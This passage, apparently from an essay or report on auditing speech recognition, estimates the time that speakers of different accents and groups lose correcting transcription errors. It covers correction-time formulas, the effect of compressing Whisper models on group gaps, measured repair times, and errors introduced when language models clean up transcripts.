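A speaker on a stage usually can't stop to correct live captions, so a captioner does it or the audience has to guess. The audience may still judge the speaker for the errors. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) showed 207 Americans one-minute clips of talks, with either accurate captions or captions full of real recognition errors. Faulty captions lowered ratings of the speaker's clarity and knowledge by about half a point on a five-point scale. For the same errors, the penalty was about the same for an American and an Indian accent, but a speaker whose accent produces more errors will face it more often. The faulty captions were unusually bad, with nearly a third of the words wrong, so half a point is probably too high for most current products.

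An audit should keep a separate total for each group that spends time dealing with recognition errors. Suppose a pharmacy hires clerks to listen to unclear recordings and fix the transcripts, so callers no longer have to repeat themselves. The callers' time gap closes, which is a real improvement, and temporal taxation in the strict sense falls because it concerns the speakers. But the errors remain, and the gap will reopen if the pharmacy cuts the clerks' hours. A single total for callers and clerks would hide time shifting from one group to the other. It would also treat a clerk's paid minute as equal to a caller's unpaid one.

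### One number or several

A single score would be useful because a buyer has to choose one supplier, and reducing one burden in the table often increases another. More confirmation prompts, for example, mean more checking but fewer wrong orders. Researchers faced this trade-off in the 1990s with two telephone agents for train timetables. One agent confirmed each detail explicitly and handled more enquiries successfully, but its conversations were about twice as long, and the evaluators had no way to tell whether success or speed mattered more.

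In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed *PARADISE*, a framework that scores a spoken dialogue system as a weighted measure of task success minus a weighted sum of costs, such as elapsed time or the number of repair utterances. A misunderstanding adds to the costs if the user corrects it and lowers the measure of success if it lasts to the end. To set the weights, evaluators ask users how satisfied they were and use regression to estimate how much success and each cost contributed to the answers. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems (2021)*, a review of the field, reports that researchers still widely use PARADISE as a baseline, although it has limitations.

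Using satisfaction to set the weights is a problem for measuring temporal taxation, because people who expect machines to fail them may mind less when it happens. Liang and Wassink found that their Gulf Coast participants blamed themselves the most and were the most likely to accept the failures and carry on. If a group like this gives a slow system a decent rating, the regression will give repetition little weight, and a system that makes them repeat everything will score well because they expected little of it.

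Adding up one person's time is much less of a problem. The time burden is the sum of the seconds they spend noticing errors, repeating, correcting, checking and switching, as long as no second is counted twice. The extra seconds from slower speech can be included too, if the auditor has measured the speaker's normal pace.

Distress and self-monitoring are hard to express as time. Wenzel and colleagues (2023), in *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, randomly assigned 108 Black and white participants to a voice assistant with a high or a low error rate. According to the summary by Kadoma and colleagues, errors left Black participants more self-conscious and with lower self-esteem than white participants. This is better evidence of an unequal burden than the surveys can give, because the study had a reference group and the experimenters controlled the errors. But the result is on a psychological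 scale, and there is no natural way to convert points on that scale into seconds. The Tucson participant reported "thinking a lot more about how I'm talking" to a machine than in daily life, but this thinking happens while the person speaks, so it may not lengthen the task at all.

An auditor could invent a rate for converting self-consciousness ratings into seconds, but that rate might decide which system comes out ahead. Suppose users of system A lose 40 seconds per task and rate their self-consciousness at 2 out of 5, while users of system B lose 30 seconds and give a rating of 2.5. If one point counts as 10 seconds, A's total is 60 seconds and B's is 55, so B is better. If a point counts as 30 seconds, the totals are 100 and 105, so A is better. The ranking flips at 20 seconds per point, and nobody knows whether the true value is above or below that, or whether a true value exists.

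Asking people what they would pay to avoid recognition errors doesn't fully measure the burden either. In Liang and Wassink's study, 63% of participants were willing to pay for better recognition. But the questionnaire combined refusal with the statement "I feel I should be compensated", so those who declined may have minded the errors just as much as those who were willing to pay. The amount people offer also depends on what they can afford.

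A single score can also become misleading once companies start to optimize for it. *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, argues that this has already happened with WER. Public leaderboards rank recognizers by an average over unrelated tests, and developers then optimize that average. A combined cost score would have the same problem. For example, a company could shorten every call by removing all confirmation prompts, but more wrong orders would then go unnoticed until later. The paper recommends keeping numerical measures but reporting several together, making clear which decision each one serves, and having affected users help judge what counts as success.

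The sensible compromise is to total the seconds for each group that loses time and report the other measures alongside: uncorrected errors by seriousness, the share of tasks people abandon, changes in how they speak, and ratings of effort and distress. For example, a new version of a pharmacy's phone line might save callers with a regional accent 20 seconds per refill but double the number of wrong doses that nobody catches. Seeing both figures would give the pharmacy good reason to reject the update, even though a combined score could have ranked it as an improvement.

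## Calculating correction time from error rates

An auditor may know each group's error rate without having timed anyone correcting the errors. Assuming a cost per error turns the error rates into a rough estimate of time. In September 2026, the team behind the April benchmark of nine models published a formula for this in *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*:

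time burden = WER × C × words per minute

Multiplying WER by words per minute gives errors per minute. Multiplying that by C, the number of seconds needed to notice, fix and check one error, gives seconds of correction per minute of speech. The time gap between two groups is the difference between their correction times.

In the main example, Whisper-large-v3 transcribed the voice commands in the Fair-Speech test set. Its WER was 9.78% for Black speakers and 3.27% for Asian speakers, the group with the lowest rate. With C set at 5 seconds, Ginjala and colleagues calculated a gap in correction time of 30.14 seconds per minute of speech.

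The difference in WER is 6.51 errors per 100 words, and correcting those errors takes 32.55 seconds. A gap of 30.14 seconds per minute of speech therefore implies a speaking rate of between 92 and 93 words per minute. At that rate, Black speakers lose about 45 seconds per minute of speech and Asian speakers about 15.

That is slow for dictation. In *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages* (Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues, 2016), students dictating short English phrases to a phone entered 153 words per minute. At that pace, the same error rates would produce a gap of 50 seconds. Fair-Speech recordings last 7.4 seconds on average, enough for about 11 words, and silence at either end probably lowers the rate. The gap for a single command is under 4 seconds. An auditor should therefore measure how fast people speak to the product being audited rather than use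 the 30-second figure.

The choice of reference group also matters. In the April benchmark, the same model had a WER of 10.2% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers, so the gap in correction time would be about 4 seconds.

Ginjala and colleagues describe the formula as a linear rescaling of WER and don't claim the arithmetic as a contribution. Its advantage is that "30 seconds a minute" is easier to understand than "6.5 percentage points". But it has the same limitations as WER, and it leaves out the time speakers spend proofreading correct text and speaking more slowly.

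### What compression does to the gap

Companies often shrink a recognizer before release so that it runs faster or fits on a phone, but audits usually test the original. Ginjala and colleagues tried three ways of shrinking Whisper models. Pruning sets some of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to zero. Quantization stores each weight less precisely, for example with four bits instead of sixteen. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the transcripts of a larger one.

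Pruning had the largest effect. Removing half the weights of Whisper-large-v3 widened the gap in correction time between Black and Asian speakers from 30.14 to 63.73 seconds, an increase of 111%. Almost all of the increase came from Black speakers' WER, which rose by 7.9 points, compared with 0.4 for Asian speakers. White speakers' WER hardly changed.

Beam search helped only a little. Normally, the model picks the most likely next piece of text at each step. With beam search, it keeps several candidate transcripts and chooses the best at the end. With five candidates, transcription took about twice as much computing, and pruning still raised the gap from 27.95 to 51.91 seconds, or 86%.

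The cause may be how the pruning method, Wanda, selects weights to remove. It removes weights that are small or that do little when the model processes a sample of recordings, which in this study was 128 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Weights that matter mostly for less common ways of speaking could look dispensable on such a sample. Ginjala and colleagues propose a similar explanation, but they couldn't test it because they did not vary the sample.

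Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, also found a widening gap, using a cruder method that needs no sample. They removed whole layers from the part of Whisper that processes sound, then connected the rest to a language model. With eight layers removed, the difference in WER between Black and Asian speakers on Fair-Speech grew from 13.5 to 24.5 points. By the formula, the time gap grew by 81%.

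Kolluri and colleagues first removed two layers, which improved overall WER from 21.6% to 21.1% but raised WER for Black speakers from 27.2% to 28.1%. A company that checked only the average would probably have been happy to release the smaller model. The researchers trained each version only once, so the small increase for Black speakers could partly reflect chance in training. The later increases are too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

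Neither study shows how compression has affected a particular product. Ginjala and colleagues could not test several compression methods that companies commonly use, because the available software did not support speech models like Whisper. In their tests, eight-bit quantization, a milder form of compression, significantly changed WER in only 7 of 427 group comparisons. An auditor should ask the supplier which version customers use and test that one.

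### Percentages, ratios and seconds

The 111% increase does not depend on C, the assumed correction time per error. Both before and after pruning, the gap is the difference in WER multiplied by C and by words per minute, so dividing one gap by the other cancels both factors. The gap in seconds does depend on C, as these results from Ginjala and colleagues show. Each pair of figures gives the gap before and after compression, in seconds per minute of speech.

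| Model and method | Groups | C = 2 | C = 5 | C = 8 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3, pruned | Black and Asian speakers | 12 → 25 | 30 → 64 | 48 → 102 | 111% |
| Whisper-medium, pruned | Black and Asian speakers | 15 → 28 | 37 → 71 | 60 → 113 | 88% |
| Whisper-small, pruned | Black and Asian speakers | 23 → 36 | 59 → 89 | 94 → 143 | 52% |
| Whisper-base, pruned | Black and Asian speakers | 40 → 50 | 100 → 124 | 160 → 199 | 24% |
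| Whisper-tiny, four-bit | African and Canadian accents | 39 → 54 | 97 → 135 | 155 → 216 | 39% |

Someone who doesn't know C can say that pruning more than doubled the gap for Whisper-large-v3, but not whether the gap started at 12 seconds or 48. They can compare two versions of a model, but they need C to decide whether callers to a benefits line lose an unacceptable amount of time.

The percentage increases are also a misleading way to compare the models. At 5 seconds per error, pruning added between 24 and 34 seconds to the gap in all four models. Whisper-large-v3 had the largest percentage increase mainly because its gap was the smallest to begin with. Even after pruning, its gap was about half that of pruned Whisper-base.

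Ratios can mislead in the opposite direction. Ginjala and colleagues report that distillation narrowed gaps in 21 of 27 settings, measuring each gap as the highest group WER divided by the lowest. The ratio clearly rose in four settings and barely moved in the other two. But distillation made recognition worse for every group, with overall WER rising by between almost nothing and 31%. The worst-served speakers therefore had more errors to correct, and the gap in correction time may have grown even where the ratio fell. When the researchers pruned Whisper-base, the ratio on Fair-Speech fell by 34% while the time gap grew by 24%.

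Kolluri and colleagues conclude that accent gaps in a collection of read English sentences persisted after pruning but did not clearly widen. The error-rate ratio between speakers with South Asian and US accents barely changed, from 1.42 before pruning to 1.39 after. But the difference grew from 4.7 points to 7.0, so the gap in correction time would be about 50% larger.

When Kolluri and colleagues lightly retrained the unpruned model with a method called LoRA, WER fell by 2.8 points for Black speakers and 2.6 points for Asian speakers. The difference between the groups therefore shrank slightly, but the ratio of Black to Asian speakers' WER rose from 1.99 to 2.20. Roll and Graham's comparison of Whisper models showed the same pattern. With eight layers removed, the same retraining widened the difference from 24.5 to 27.1 points. The difference is the right measure for an audit of lost time,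 which can also report the ratio.

### Runaway transcripts

Four-bit quantization did little damage to Whisper-large-v3. In Common Voice, a public collection of read sentences, the only statistically clear increase in errors was less than one point, for speakers from England with one of the two four-bit methods. Whisper-tiny, the smallest model and a more likely choice for a phone, degraded much more. Besides ordinary errors, it produced more runaway transcripts, in which the model keeps repeating phrases or writes far more than the speaker said.

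Ginjala and colleagues counted a transcript as a runaway if it contained more than five repeated five-word sequences or was over three times as long as the correct text. With the four-bit method HQQ, the runaway rate rose sharply for several West African accents, from 4.5% to 30.3% for Kanuri speakers, from 1.5% to 9.2% for Hausa speakers, and from 1.2% to 6.3% for Yoruba speakers. The Kanuri figures come from only 66 recordings, in which runaways rose from 3 to 20, but the Yoruba figures come from 648. HQQ significantly raised the rate for seven of the 62 accents, while the other four-bit method, NF4, did so for one. Knowing only that a product uses four-bit quantization is therefore not enough to predict which speakers will have trouble with it.

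The formula cannot sensibly estimate the time lost to these failures. Suppose the recognizer adds 100 words to a short command. At 5 seconds per error, the formula gives a correction time of more than eight minutes, although someone looking at a screen could delete the whole text with a tap and start again. On a phone line, the same transcript might send the caller to the wrong department and waste far more time than a single wrong word would. Ginjala and colleagues leave runaways out of the group error rates and report them separately, and an audit should do the same.

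### Checking Choi and Choi's estimates

Choi and Choi estimated lost time a year before the formula appeared. They assumed that each error takes 10 to 15 seconds to identify, repeat and verify. Citing the study by Koenecke and colleagues, they estimated that a five-minute customer service call could take a speaker of African American English an extra 2 to 3 minutes.

The formula gives a much higher figure. A caller who talks for half of the five minutes at 130 words per minute would say 325 words. At that study's average WERs of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, a Black caller would face 52 more errors than a white caller. At 10 to 15 seconds each, correcting them all would take 9 to 13 minutes, about twice as long as the call.

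Fixing 12 errors takes two minutes at 10 seconds each, or three minutes at 15 seconds each. The estimate therefore assumes that the caller fixes only about 23% of the 52 extra errors, or says only about 75 words. Choi and Choi state neither assumption. The first is quite plausible for a phone call, because the caller can't see the transcript and has no reason to object to a missing "the" if the agent still does the right thing.

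Newer error rates reduce the conflict but don't remove it. With the WERs for Whisper-large-v3 on Fair-Speech, the same caller would face 21 extra errors, or 3.5 to 5.3 minutes of correction. Those rates come from short commands, and conversation is harder to transcribe. Mojarad and Tang found WERs between 28.5% and 56.4% when five freely available systems transcribed conversational African American English. The best of the five was a version of Whisper-tiny, so the strongest current products would probably do better. The 35% from 2020 is probably too high for those products, but it is not obviously out of date for a small model on a cheap device.

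Choi and Choi estimate that a professional with 20 voice interactions a day loses 30 to 45 minutes, or 90 to 135 seconds per interaction. This doesn't match their estimate of 2 to 3 minutes per phone call, which would add up to 40 to 60 minutes a day, so they must have shorter interactions in mind. Their total of 180 hours a year requires 240 working days at 45 minutes a day, the top of their range.

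### How many errors people repair

The formula assumes that someone fixes every error. In practice, the share varies a lot with the setting.

The share of errors that get corrected is highest where accuracy matters and someone is paid to check. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 hospital notes from dictation to signature. The recognizer made 8,161 errors. After professional transcriptionists had edited the notes, 461 remained, and 328 were still there when the doctors signed, so about 96% had been corrected. The doctors, who had dictated the notes, removed 29% of the errors that reached them, which is under 2% of the original number. For these notes, a formula that calculates correction time from error rates would mostly be estimating the transcriptionists' time.

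People dictating to a phone in the laboratory also fixed most errors. In the study by Ruan and colleagues, 24 native English speakers corrected errors in 3.93% of their input and left errors in 0.55%, so they fixed about 88% of them. Mandarin speakers fixed about 76%. These shares are probably higher than in daily life, where someone writing to a friend has no correct version to compare with. The participants sat in a quiet room and copied phrases that the app displayed just above their own text.

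People leave more errors uncorrected at home. In *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) recorded 15 older adults using Amazon's Alexa for four weeks. They counted 346 errors, treating a failed attempt and its retries as one error. The participants eventually resolved 160 (46%), never retried 108, and gave up on the other 78 after at least one retry.

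Misrecognitions were a minority of these errors. More often, Alexa transcribed the words correctly but misunderstood the request or couldn't carry it out. An immediate retry fixed speech recognition errors 32% of the time, compared with 20% for Alexa's other errors, so 46% may be too low for misrecognition alone.

An auditor can add the share to the formula:

time burden = WER × share repaired × C × words per minute

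If both groups repair the same share of errors, the 30-second gap for Whisper-large-v3 becomes 14 seconds at 46%, 27 seconds at 88% and 29 seconds at 96%. These figures are somewhat low because people also spend time on repairs that fail. For example, the 78 errors that the Alexa users tried to fix and then abandoned would add no time under this version of the formula. Each repeated attempt may also take longer than the last, which a single value of C cannot represent.

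If the two groups repair different shares of their errors, the adjusted gap can be badly misleading. Suppose that Black speakers, tired of corrections that don't work, repair only half of their errors, while Asian speakers repair 90%. The gap falls from 30 seconds to 9, but Black speakers are no better off, because they now leave about 4.5 errors uncorrected per minute of speech, compared with 0.3 for Asian speakers.

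Most people will also put up with only so much correction, because at some point typing is faster. The students in the phone study typed 52 English words per minute. At that speed, typing the 93 words in a minute of speech takes about 107 seconds, so dictation stops saving time once corrections take more than 47 seconds per minute of speech. With C at 5 seconds, the burden on Black speakers is just under 47 seconds with the original Whisper-large-v3 and about 80 seconds with the pruned version.

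A Black user who types as fast as those students would therefore do better to switch to typing than to spend 80 seconds correcting the pruned version's errors. The actual loss would be the time wasted before switching plus the extra time typing takes. Someone who can't use a keyboard doesn't have that option, so the larger figure may be realistic for them.

### When the cost per error differs

The formula also uses the same C for everyone. This would be wrong if the speakers with the highest error rates have to correct errors by voice, since the recognizer is more likely to misunderstand their corrections too. Suppose each error takes Black speakers 8 seconds to correct and Asian speakers 5. The gap with the original Whisper-large-v3 would rise from 30 seconds to about 57, even though neither group's WER has changed. Researchers would have to time real corrections to find out whether such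 a difference exists and how large it is.

The 111% increase is also subject to this problem. C cancels only if the average error takes the same time to correct in both groups and in both versions of the model, and pruning changes the kinds of errors as well as their number. Missing words made up 61% of the increase in errors for Black speakers and 34% of the increase for Asian speakers. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, points out that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to recognize what isn't there. If this raised the average correction time per error from 5 seconds to 6 after pruning, the gap would grow by 154% instead of 111%. If people overlooked the missing words, they would lose less time than the formula predicts but send more messages with errors.

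The underlying recordings can't be used to measure how long correction takes, because nobody corrected anything. Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, built Fair-Speech by paying 593 people in the United States to record commands for a voice assistant. The speakers were not trying to get a song played or a message sent, so they had no failed request to repeat. The 30 seconds is an estimate of how long correction would take if people fixed every error at an assumed speed.

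For these recordings, Veliche and colleagues gave people broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song, and let them choose their own words because reading aloud sounds less natural. Ginjala and colleagues are therefore not quite right to call the recordings read speech. Differences in wording may explain part of the gaps on Fair-Speech, including those in the April benchmark, so an auditor can't attribute the whole gap to pronunciation. The extra errors are still just as much of a burden, because people also choose their own words when they use the product.

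## Measuring how long one error takes to fix

The formula that converts error rates into lost time needs a value for C, the number of seconds it takes to fix one error. Ginjala and colleagues tried 2, 5 and 8 seconds, and Choi and Choi assumed 10 to 15, but neither team timed anyone. In studies that timed corrections, the reported figures work out to about 5 to 35 seconds per error, depending largely on the tool.

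### What to time

Dealing with an error means noticing that something is wrong, locating the wrong words, fixing them and checking the result. Suppose someone dictates "meet me at the back" and the phone shows "meet me at the bark". They look at the screen for 3 seconds before touching it, take 1.5 seconds to get the cursor onto "bark", type the correction in 3.5 seconds, and reread the message for 2 seconds before sending it. C for that error is 10 seconds, of which typing took only 3.5.

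A screen log with timestamps can capture all four steps if the auditor decides in advance where each one ends. Noticing ends with the user's first reaction, and locating ends when the cursor or selection is on the wrong words. Fixing ends with the last change to those words, and checking ends when the user sends the text or moves on. Zapata and Kirkedal (2015), in *Assessing the Performance of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, used software that logs the time people spend typing corrections separately from their total time in the document.

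Noticing an error is the hardest step to time because nothing happens on the screen. Liang, Al Madi and colleagues (2025), in *Desirable Unfamiliarity*, tracked the eyes of 20 students who dictated social media posts of 250 to 300 words. The students spent only 7% to 11% of their speaking time actively reading the text, so they probably noticed many errors only afterwards. Timing therefore has to continue while people review what they dictated.

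When users hear the text instead of seeing it, the auditor can time how long they take to say whether it is right. Nowrin and Vertanen (2025) did this with single sentences in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*. People answered about 2 seconds after playback ended, or 4.5 to 5.4 seconds after it began.

### Measured correction times

In *Effects of WER on ASR Correction Interfaces for Mobile Text Entry*, Murad, Munteanu and Stuerzlinger (2019) asked ten computer science students to dictate three text messages to a tablet and correct the results. The tablet displayed prepared output instead of transcribing the students' speech. The researchers had produced this output from recordings in an American and a Scottish accent, so each message came in a more accurate and a less accurate version. Each word headed a column of up to eight alternatives,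 and the students tapped or swiped to choose the right ones.

| Message | Recording | WER | Average correction time | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting in a room | American | 28% | 21 s | 5th |
| Meeting in a room | Scottish | 44% | 91 s | 1st |
| Shop about to close | American | 31% | 34 s | 3rd |
| Shop about to close | Scottish | 36% | 24 s | 6th |
| Studying at a café | American | 20% | 28 s | 2nd |
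| Studying at a café | Scottish | 52% | 53 s | 4th |

All ten students saw the six versions in the same order, which makes the most striking result, the 91 seconds, hard to interpret because it came from the first task, when the interface was unfamiliar. The less accurate version of the shop message came last, so practice could also explain why it took less time than the more accurate one. The less accurate version of the café message also came after the more accurate one, but it took nearly twice as long, which practice can't explain. That comparison is the study's best evidence that a higher WER adds time.

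Dividing each time by the number of wrong words gives roughly 5 to 14 seconds per error. Both extremes come from the message about the room. The time also depended on where the errors were, since scattered errors took longer to fix than adjacent ones. Students also often forgot what they had dictated by the time they had read all the columns. In the authors' copy of the paper, the table that should list the errors left after correction repeats the numbers of taps, so readers can't tell whether the quick corrections were also good ones.

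Correcting errors without using hands takes longer. In *Say it or AI it* (Li, Guilmet and colleagues, 2025), 16 people in virtual reality headsets selected wrong words by looking at them, then either spoke a replacement or let a language model suggest one. A sentence with one error took 35 seconds by voice and 18 seconds with the model. Voice was slow partly because people needed 2.5 attempts on average.

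Correcting a sentence with two to four errors by voice took 34 seconds, about the same as correcting a sentence with one, so the time per error fell to between 8 and 17 seconds. The participants could replace several words at once, and they had already practised on the easier sentences. A value of C measured on single-error sentences would therefore be too high for a speaker whose errors come in clusters.

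Some corrections take up other people's time too. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a small pilot in which three of the researchers told a meeting assistant aloud when it had credited a remark to the wrong person. Corrections took 7 to 35 seconds, with a median of 18.5. If the other two people wait, a correction of median length takes almost a minute of the group's combined time.

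Correcting live captions takes even more time per error, because the correctors have to listen the whole time. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) had 20 groups of three people correct the captions of a ten-minute German video as it played. On average, they cut WER from 9.3% to 6.2%, or about 43 fewer errors in 1,381 words. Each group spent a combined half hour on this, or about 43 seconds per error removed. The correctors also missed some of the content. They answered an average of four questions about the video correctly, compared with 5.5 for people who just watched it.

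Older studies usually reported the share of time that people spent correcting errors. *Errors?* (Bao, 2023) cites two such figures. Sighted users of a desktop dictation program spent 66% of their time editing, and blind users in a 2013 study of speech input on mobile devices spent more than 80%, mostly backspacing and retyping. The students in the phone experiment by Ruan and colleagues spent only 8.5% of their time on corrections, but they had a much better recognizer and a touchscreen keyboard to fix its mistakes. The older percentages are therefore not a good guide to current products. None of the three percentages is enough to calculate C, which also requires the number of errors.

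### Errors that nobody notices

A short correction time can mean that an error was easy to fix or that the user missed it. In Bao's larger experiment, 18 people read phrases aloud to a recognizer programmed to sometimes display its second-best guess. That guess tends to be a believable mistake, such as "train" for "trip". Participants could correct each phrase once, by repeating the wrong part.

When Bao injected no errors, 17% of the phrases people submitted still contained a mistake. This rose to 24% when Bao injected errors into a quarter of the phrases and 29% when Bao injected them into half. Yet people entered text at about the same speed in all three conditions, and checking time rose only from 6.8 seconds per phrase with no injected errors to 8.0 seconds with errors injected into half the phrases. An audit that measured only time would have missed most of the difference. The design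 kept times short by not allowing a second correction, but real users who give up after one attempt would produce the same pattern.

Bao also concludes that people become less likely to detect errors as a system becomes less reliable, but the results don't seem to support this. The share of all phrases that contained an error nobody tried to fix rose from 5.6% to 6.5% and then 8.1%, because there were more wrong phrases to miss. Judging by how often people used their correction attempt, they overlooked roughly a fifth of the wrong phrases when Bao injected no errors and roughly a sixth when Bao injected the most, so they were, if anything, slightly more alert. More errors would likewise get through for a group of speakers with a higher WER, even if they checked just as carefully as everyone else.

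People reread every phrase, including the correct ones, so much of the checking time depends on the number of phrases rather than the number of errors. At 6.8 seconds per phrase, someone with one error in ten phrases would spend 68 seconds checking per error, and someone with five errors would spend about 14. If an auditor included all of that time in C, each error would appear to take the least time to fix for the speakers who have the most errors.

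People miss even more errors when they can't see the text. The 48 listeners in Nowrin and Vertanen's study located 62% of missing words, 49% of wrong words and 2% of added words. They were native English speakers in their own surroundings and had the original sentence to compare with, so a caller relying on memory would probably do worse. Yet in every playback condition, at least 86% of them said errors were easy to identify, so asking users whether they catch mistakes can't replace testing them.

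In the headset study, the fastest method left the most errors. For sentences with several errors, correction took 26 seconds with the language model, 34 by voice, and 40 with a version that let people switch between the two. At the end, 41% of words were still wrong with the model, 17% by voice, and 12% with switching. The difference in time between voice and switching was not statistically significant, but the model was clearly faster and less accurate than the other two.

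### When a language model cleans up the text

Some current dictation products run the transcript through a language model before the user sees it. This can save people corrections, but the model can also introduce errors. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribe Russian and English recordings and then correct its own drafts. It introduced errors into 13% to 32% of the correct drafts when it worked without the audio, compared with 1% to 3% when it had the audio.

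Some of these errors were only differences in spelling, such as a compound written as two words. Others were serious. In medical dictation, the model changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". When a separate recognizer misheard the antifungal drug oxiconazole as "oxyconosol", the model changed it to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller. The overall WER of that recognizer's medical transcripts was practically unchanged at about 16% after cleanup without the audio, because the new errors cancelled out the repairs.

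A doctor would probably notice "oxyconosol" because it is not a word, but could much more easily miss "Oxycontin", which is a real drug. The cleaned-up note could therefore take less time to correct and be more dangerous. Kudryavtsev and colleagues tested only software, so they did not measure how many of these errors clinicians would catch. A second model, Voxtral, rarely edited anything and did not show the same pattern, and newer models may differ from both, so an auditor has to test the product's actual combination of recognizer and language model.

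User satisfaction won't reveal whether the final text differs from what the speaker meant. The students in the eye-tracking study by Liang and colleagues preferred a language model's condensed version of their dictation to the other displays and found it easier to read, even though it contained words they had not said. That may be a good tradeoff for a social media post, but an audit of a tool like this should ask speakers to compare the final text with what they meant.

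### Whether the cost differs between groups

None of these studies timed native and non-native speakers on the same errors. Nowrin and Vertanen recruited only native speakers. Ten of Bao's 18 participants had a first language other than English, but Bao does not report their correction times separately. Only three people did the correction task in Zapata and Kirkedal's study, each in a different language. In the tablet experiment, the Scottish accent was in the recordings, not the students' own speech.

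There is slightly more evidence on blind users. In a study by Hong and colleagues, cited by Nowrin and Vertanen, blind people identified 42% of errors by ear and sighted people 38%, a difference that was not significant. Blind people's experience with synthesized speech did not make them much better at catching errors. But sighted people usually read their dictation, so in everyday use blind people are likely to miss more. They also have more trouble getting to an error once they notice it. Being able to correct an error by repeating only the wrong words would help, because the software could find where they belong, but *Perceptions of Blind Adults on Non-Visual Mobile Text Entry* (2024) reports that commercial recognizers did not yet offer this.

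People who can't use their hands have to find and fix errors by voice, and the recognizer may get those commands wrong too. In *VoiceAlign*, Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah (2026) watched 16 people correct text with Apple's Voice Control. Each correction took 4.9 commands on average, and 27% of the commands failed. A misspelled word was especially hard to select because it wasn't in the recognizer's vocabulary, so people typically selected the word next to it and then moved over. The test paragraphs also repeated the same sentence several times, which added commands that an ordinary document would not need.

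The researchers then added a language model that rewrote each command into the form Voice Control accepts. This cut the average to 3.7 commands and the failure rate to 14%. Nearly all the improvement came from commands that had failed because people paused too long or used the wrong wording. Failures caused by misrecognized words rose from about 8% of commands to about 10%. Speakers whose words the recognizer often gets wrong would therefore gain the least, and would probably still have a higher C than other users. This is an inference, because Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah counted commands rather than seconds and did not specifically recruit people with accents or motor impairments.

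From this evidence, I think C varies more with how people correct errors than with who they are, but the two are hard to separate when some people can correct errors in only one way.

### When retyping is faster

The error rate above which typing is faster depends on how fast the person types and speaks as well as on C. If someone types t words per minute and speaks s words per minute, each word takes 60/t seconds to type and 60/s + WER × C seconds to dictate and correct. The two are equal when

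WER = (60/t − 60/s) / C

The table gives this break-even WER for someone who dictates 130 words per minute. The first row uses the typing speed of the students in the phone experiment, and the other two rows use illustrative speeds.

| Typing speed | C = 5 s | C = 10 s | C = 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 words per minute | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| 25 words per minute | 39% | 19% | 13% |
| 10 words per minute | over 100% | 55% | 37% |

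The few measurements are in the same range. Zapata and Kirkedal had three people correct their own dictation. One, a Spanish-accented speaker of English, was almost no faster than when typing if the recognizer was 83% accurate, but 23% faster if it was 86% accurate. Another, a Spanish-accented speaker of French, was only 9% faster than when typing at 89% accuracy, so that person's break-even point was probably nearer 12% errors than 17%. The researchers calculated accuracy from the number of keystrokes needed to repair the text, which is not quite the same as WER.

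Kuhn and colleagues cite a higher threshold of 30% for correcting a transcript rather than writing one from scratch. That threshold applies to transcribing someone else's speech, which takes longer than typing one's own words.

Fast typists will abandon a poor speech recognizer long before slow typists do. The people who keep using it may be those with the most to lose from switching, so a company's logs can show heavy use of dictation by a group that the recognizer serves badly.

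### Estimating C for one product

An auditor can estimate C with a modest experiment:

1. Collect real mistakes that the product makes with each group of speakers. Use them to prepare messages with no errors, one error and three errors, and give every group the same set.
2. Recruit people who use the product, including some who correct by ear or by voice if customers do. Let them practise first, and vary the order of the messages from person to person.
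3. Give them a reason to care about the result, such as a small payment for each correct message. Log the four steps and save the final text.
4. Subtract the average time for messages without errors from the time for messages with errors, then divide by the number of errors. Keep the time spent on error-free messages as a separate cost per message.
5. Report the median for each group, the range across users, and the errors left at the end.

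Suppose people take 6 seconds to read and send a correct message and 27 seconds to deal with one that has three errors, of which they fix 2.5 on average. The errors add 21 seconds, or 7 seconds per error present and 8.4 per error repaired. The version of the formula that multiplies by the share of errors repaired should use 8.4 seconds, because using 7 would adjust for the unrepaired errors twice.

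The range matters more than the median. If the middle half of users needed between 5 and 13 seconds per error, the gap Ginjala and colleagues calculated for Whisper-large-v3 would be 30 to 78 seconds per minute of speech, assuming people fixed every error. An auditor who finds different values for two groups should calculate each group's time burden with its own range before subtracting one from the other.

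## Counting repeated attempts

A caller who tells a pharmacy's phone line "refill my blood pressure pills" and is sent to the wrong department usually has to repeat the whole request, whereas someone dictating a message can correct just the wrong word. *MUESLI* (Cesari, Franco and colleagues, 2008) describes the same routine with voice command systems, where the user repeats a phrase until the system recognizes it correctly. The time lost then depends on the number of attempts, which rises faster than the word error rate.

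### A simple model

Assume that the recognizer gets each word wrong with probability w, whatever happens to the other words, and that a command works only if every word is right. A command of n words then succeeds with probability p = (1 − w)^n. A caller whose attempt fails is back at the start, so the average number of attempts, A, is one attempt plus, with probability 1 − p, another A attempts. Solving A = 1 + (1 − p)A gives

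average attempts = 1/p = 1/(1 − w)^n

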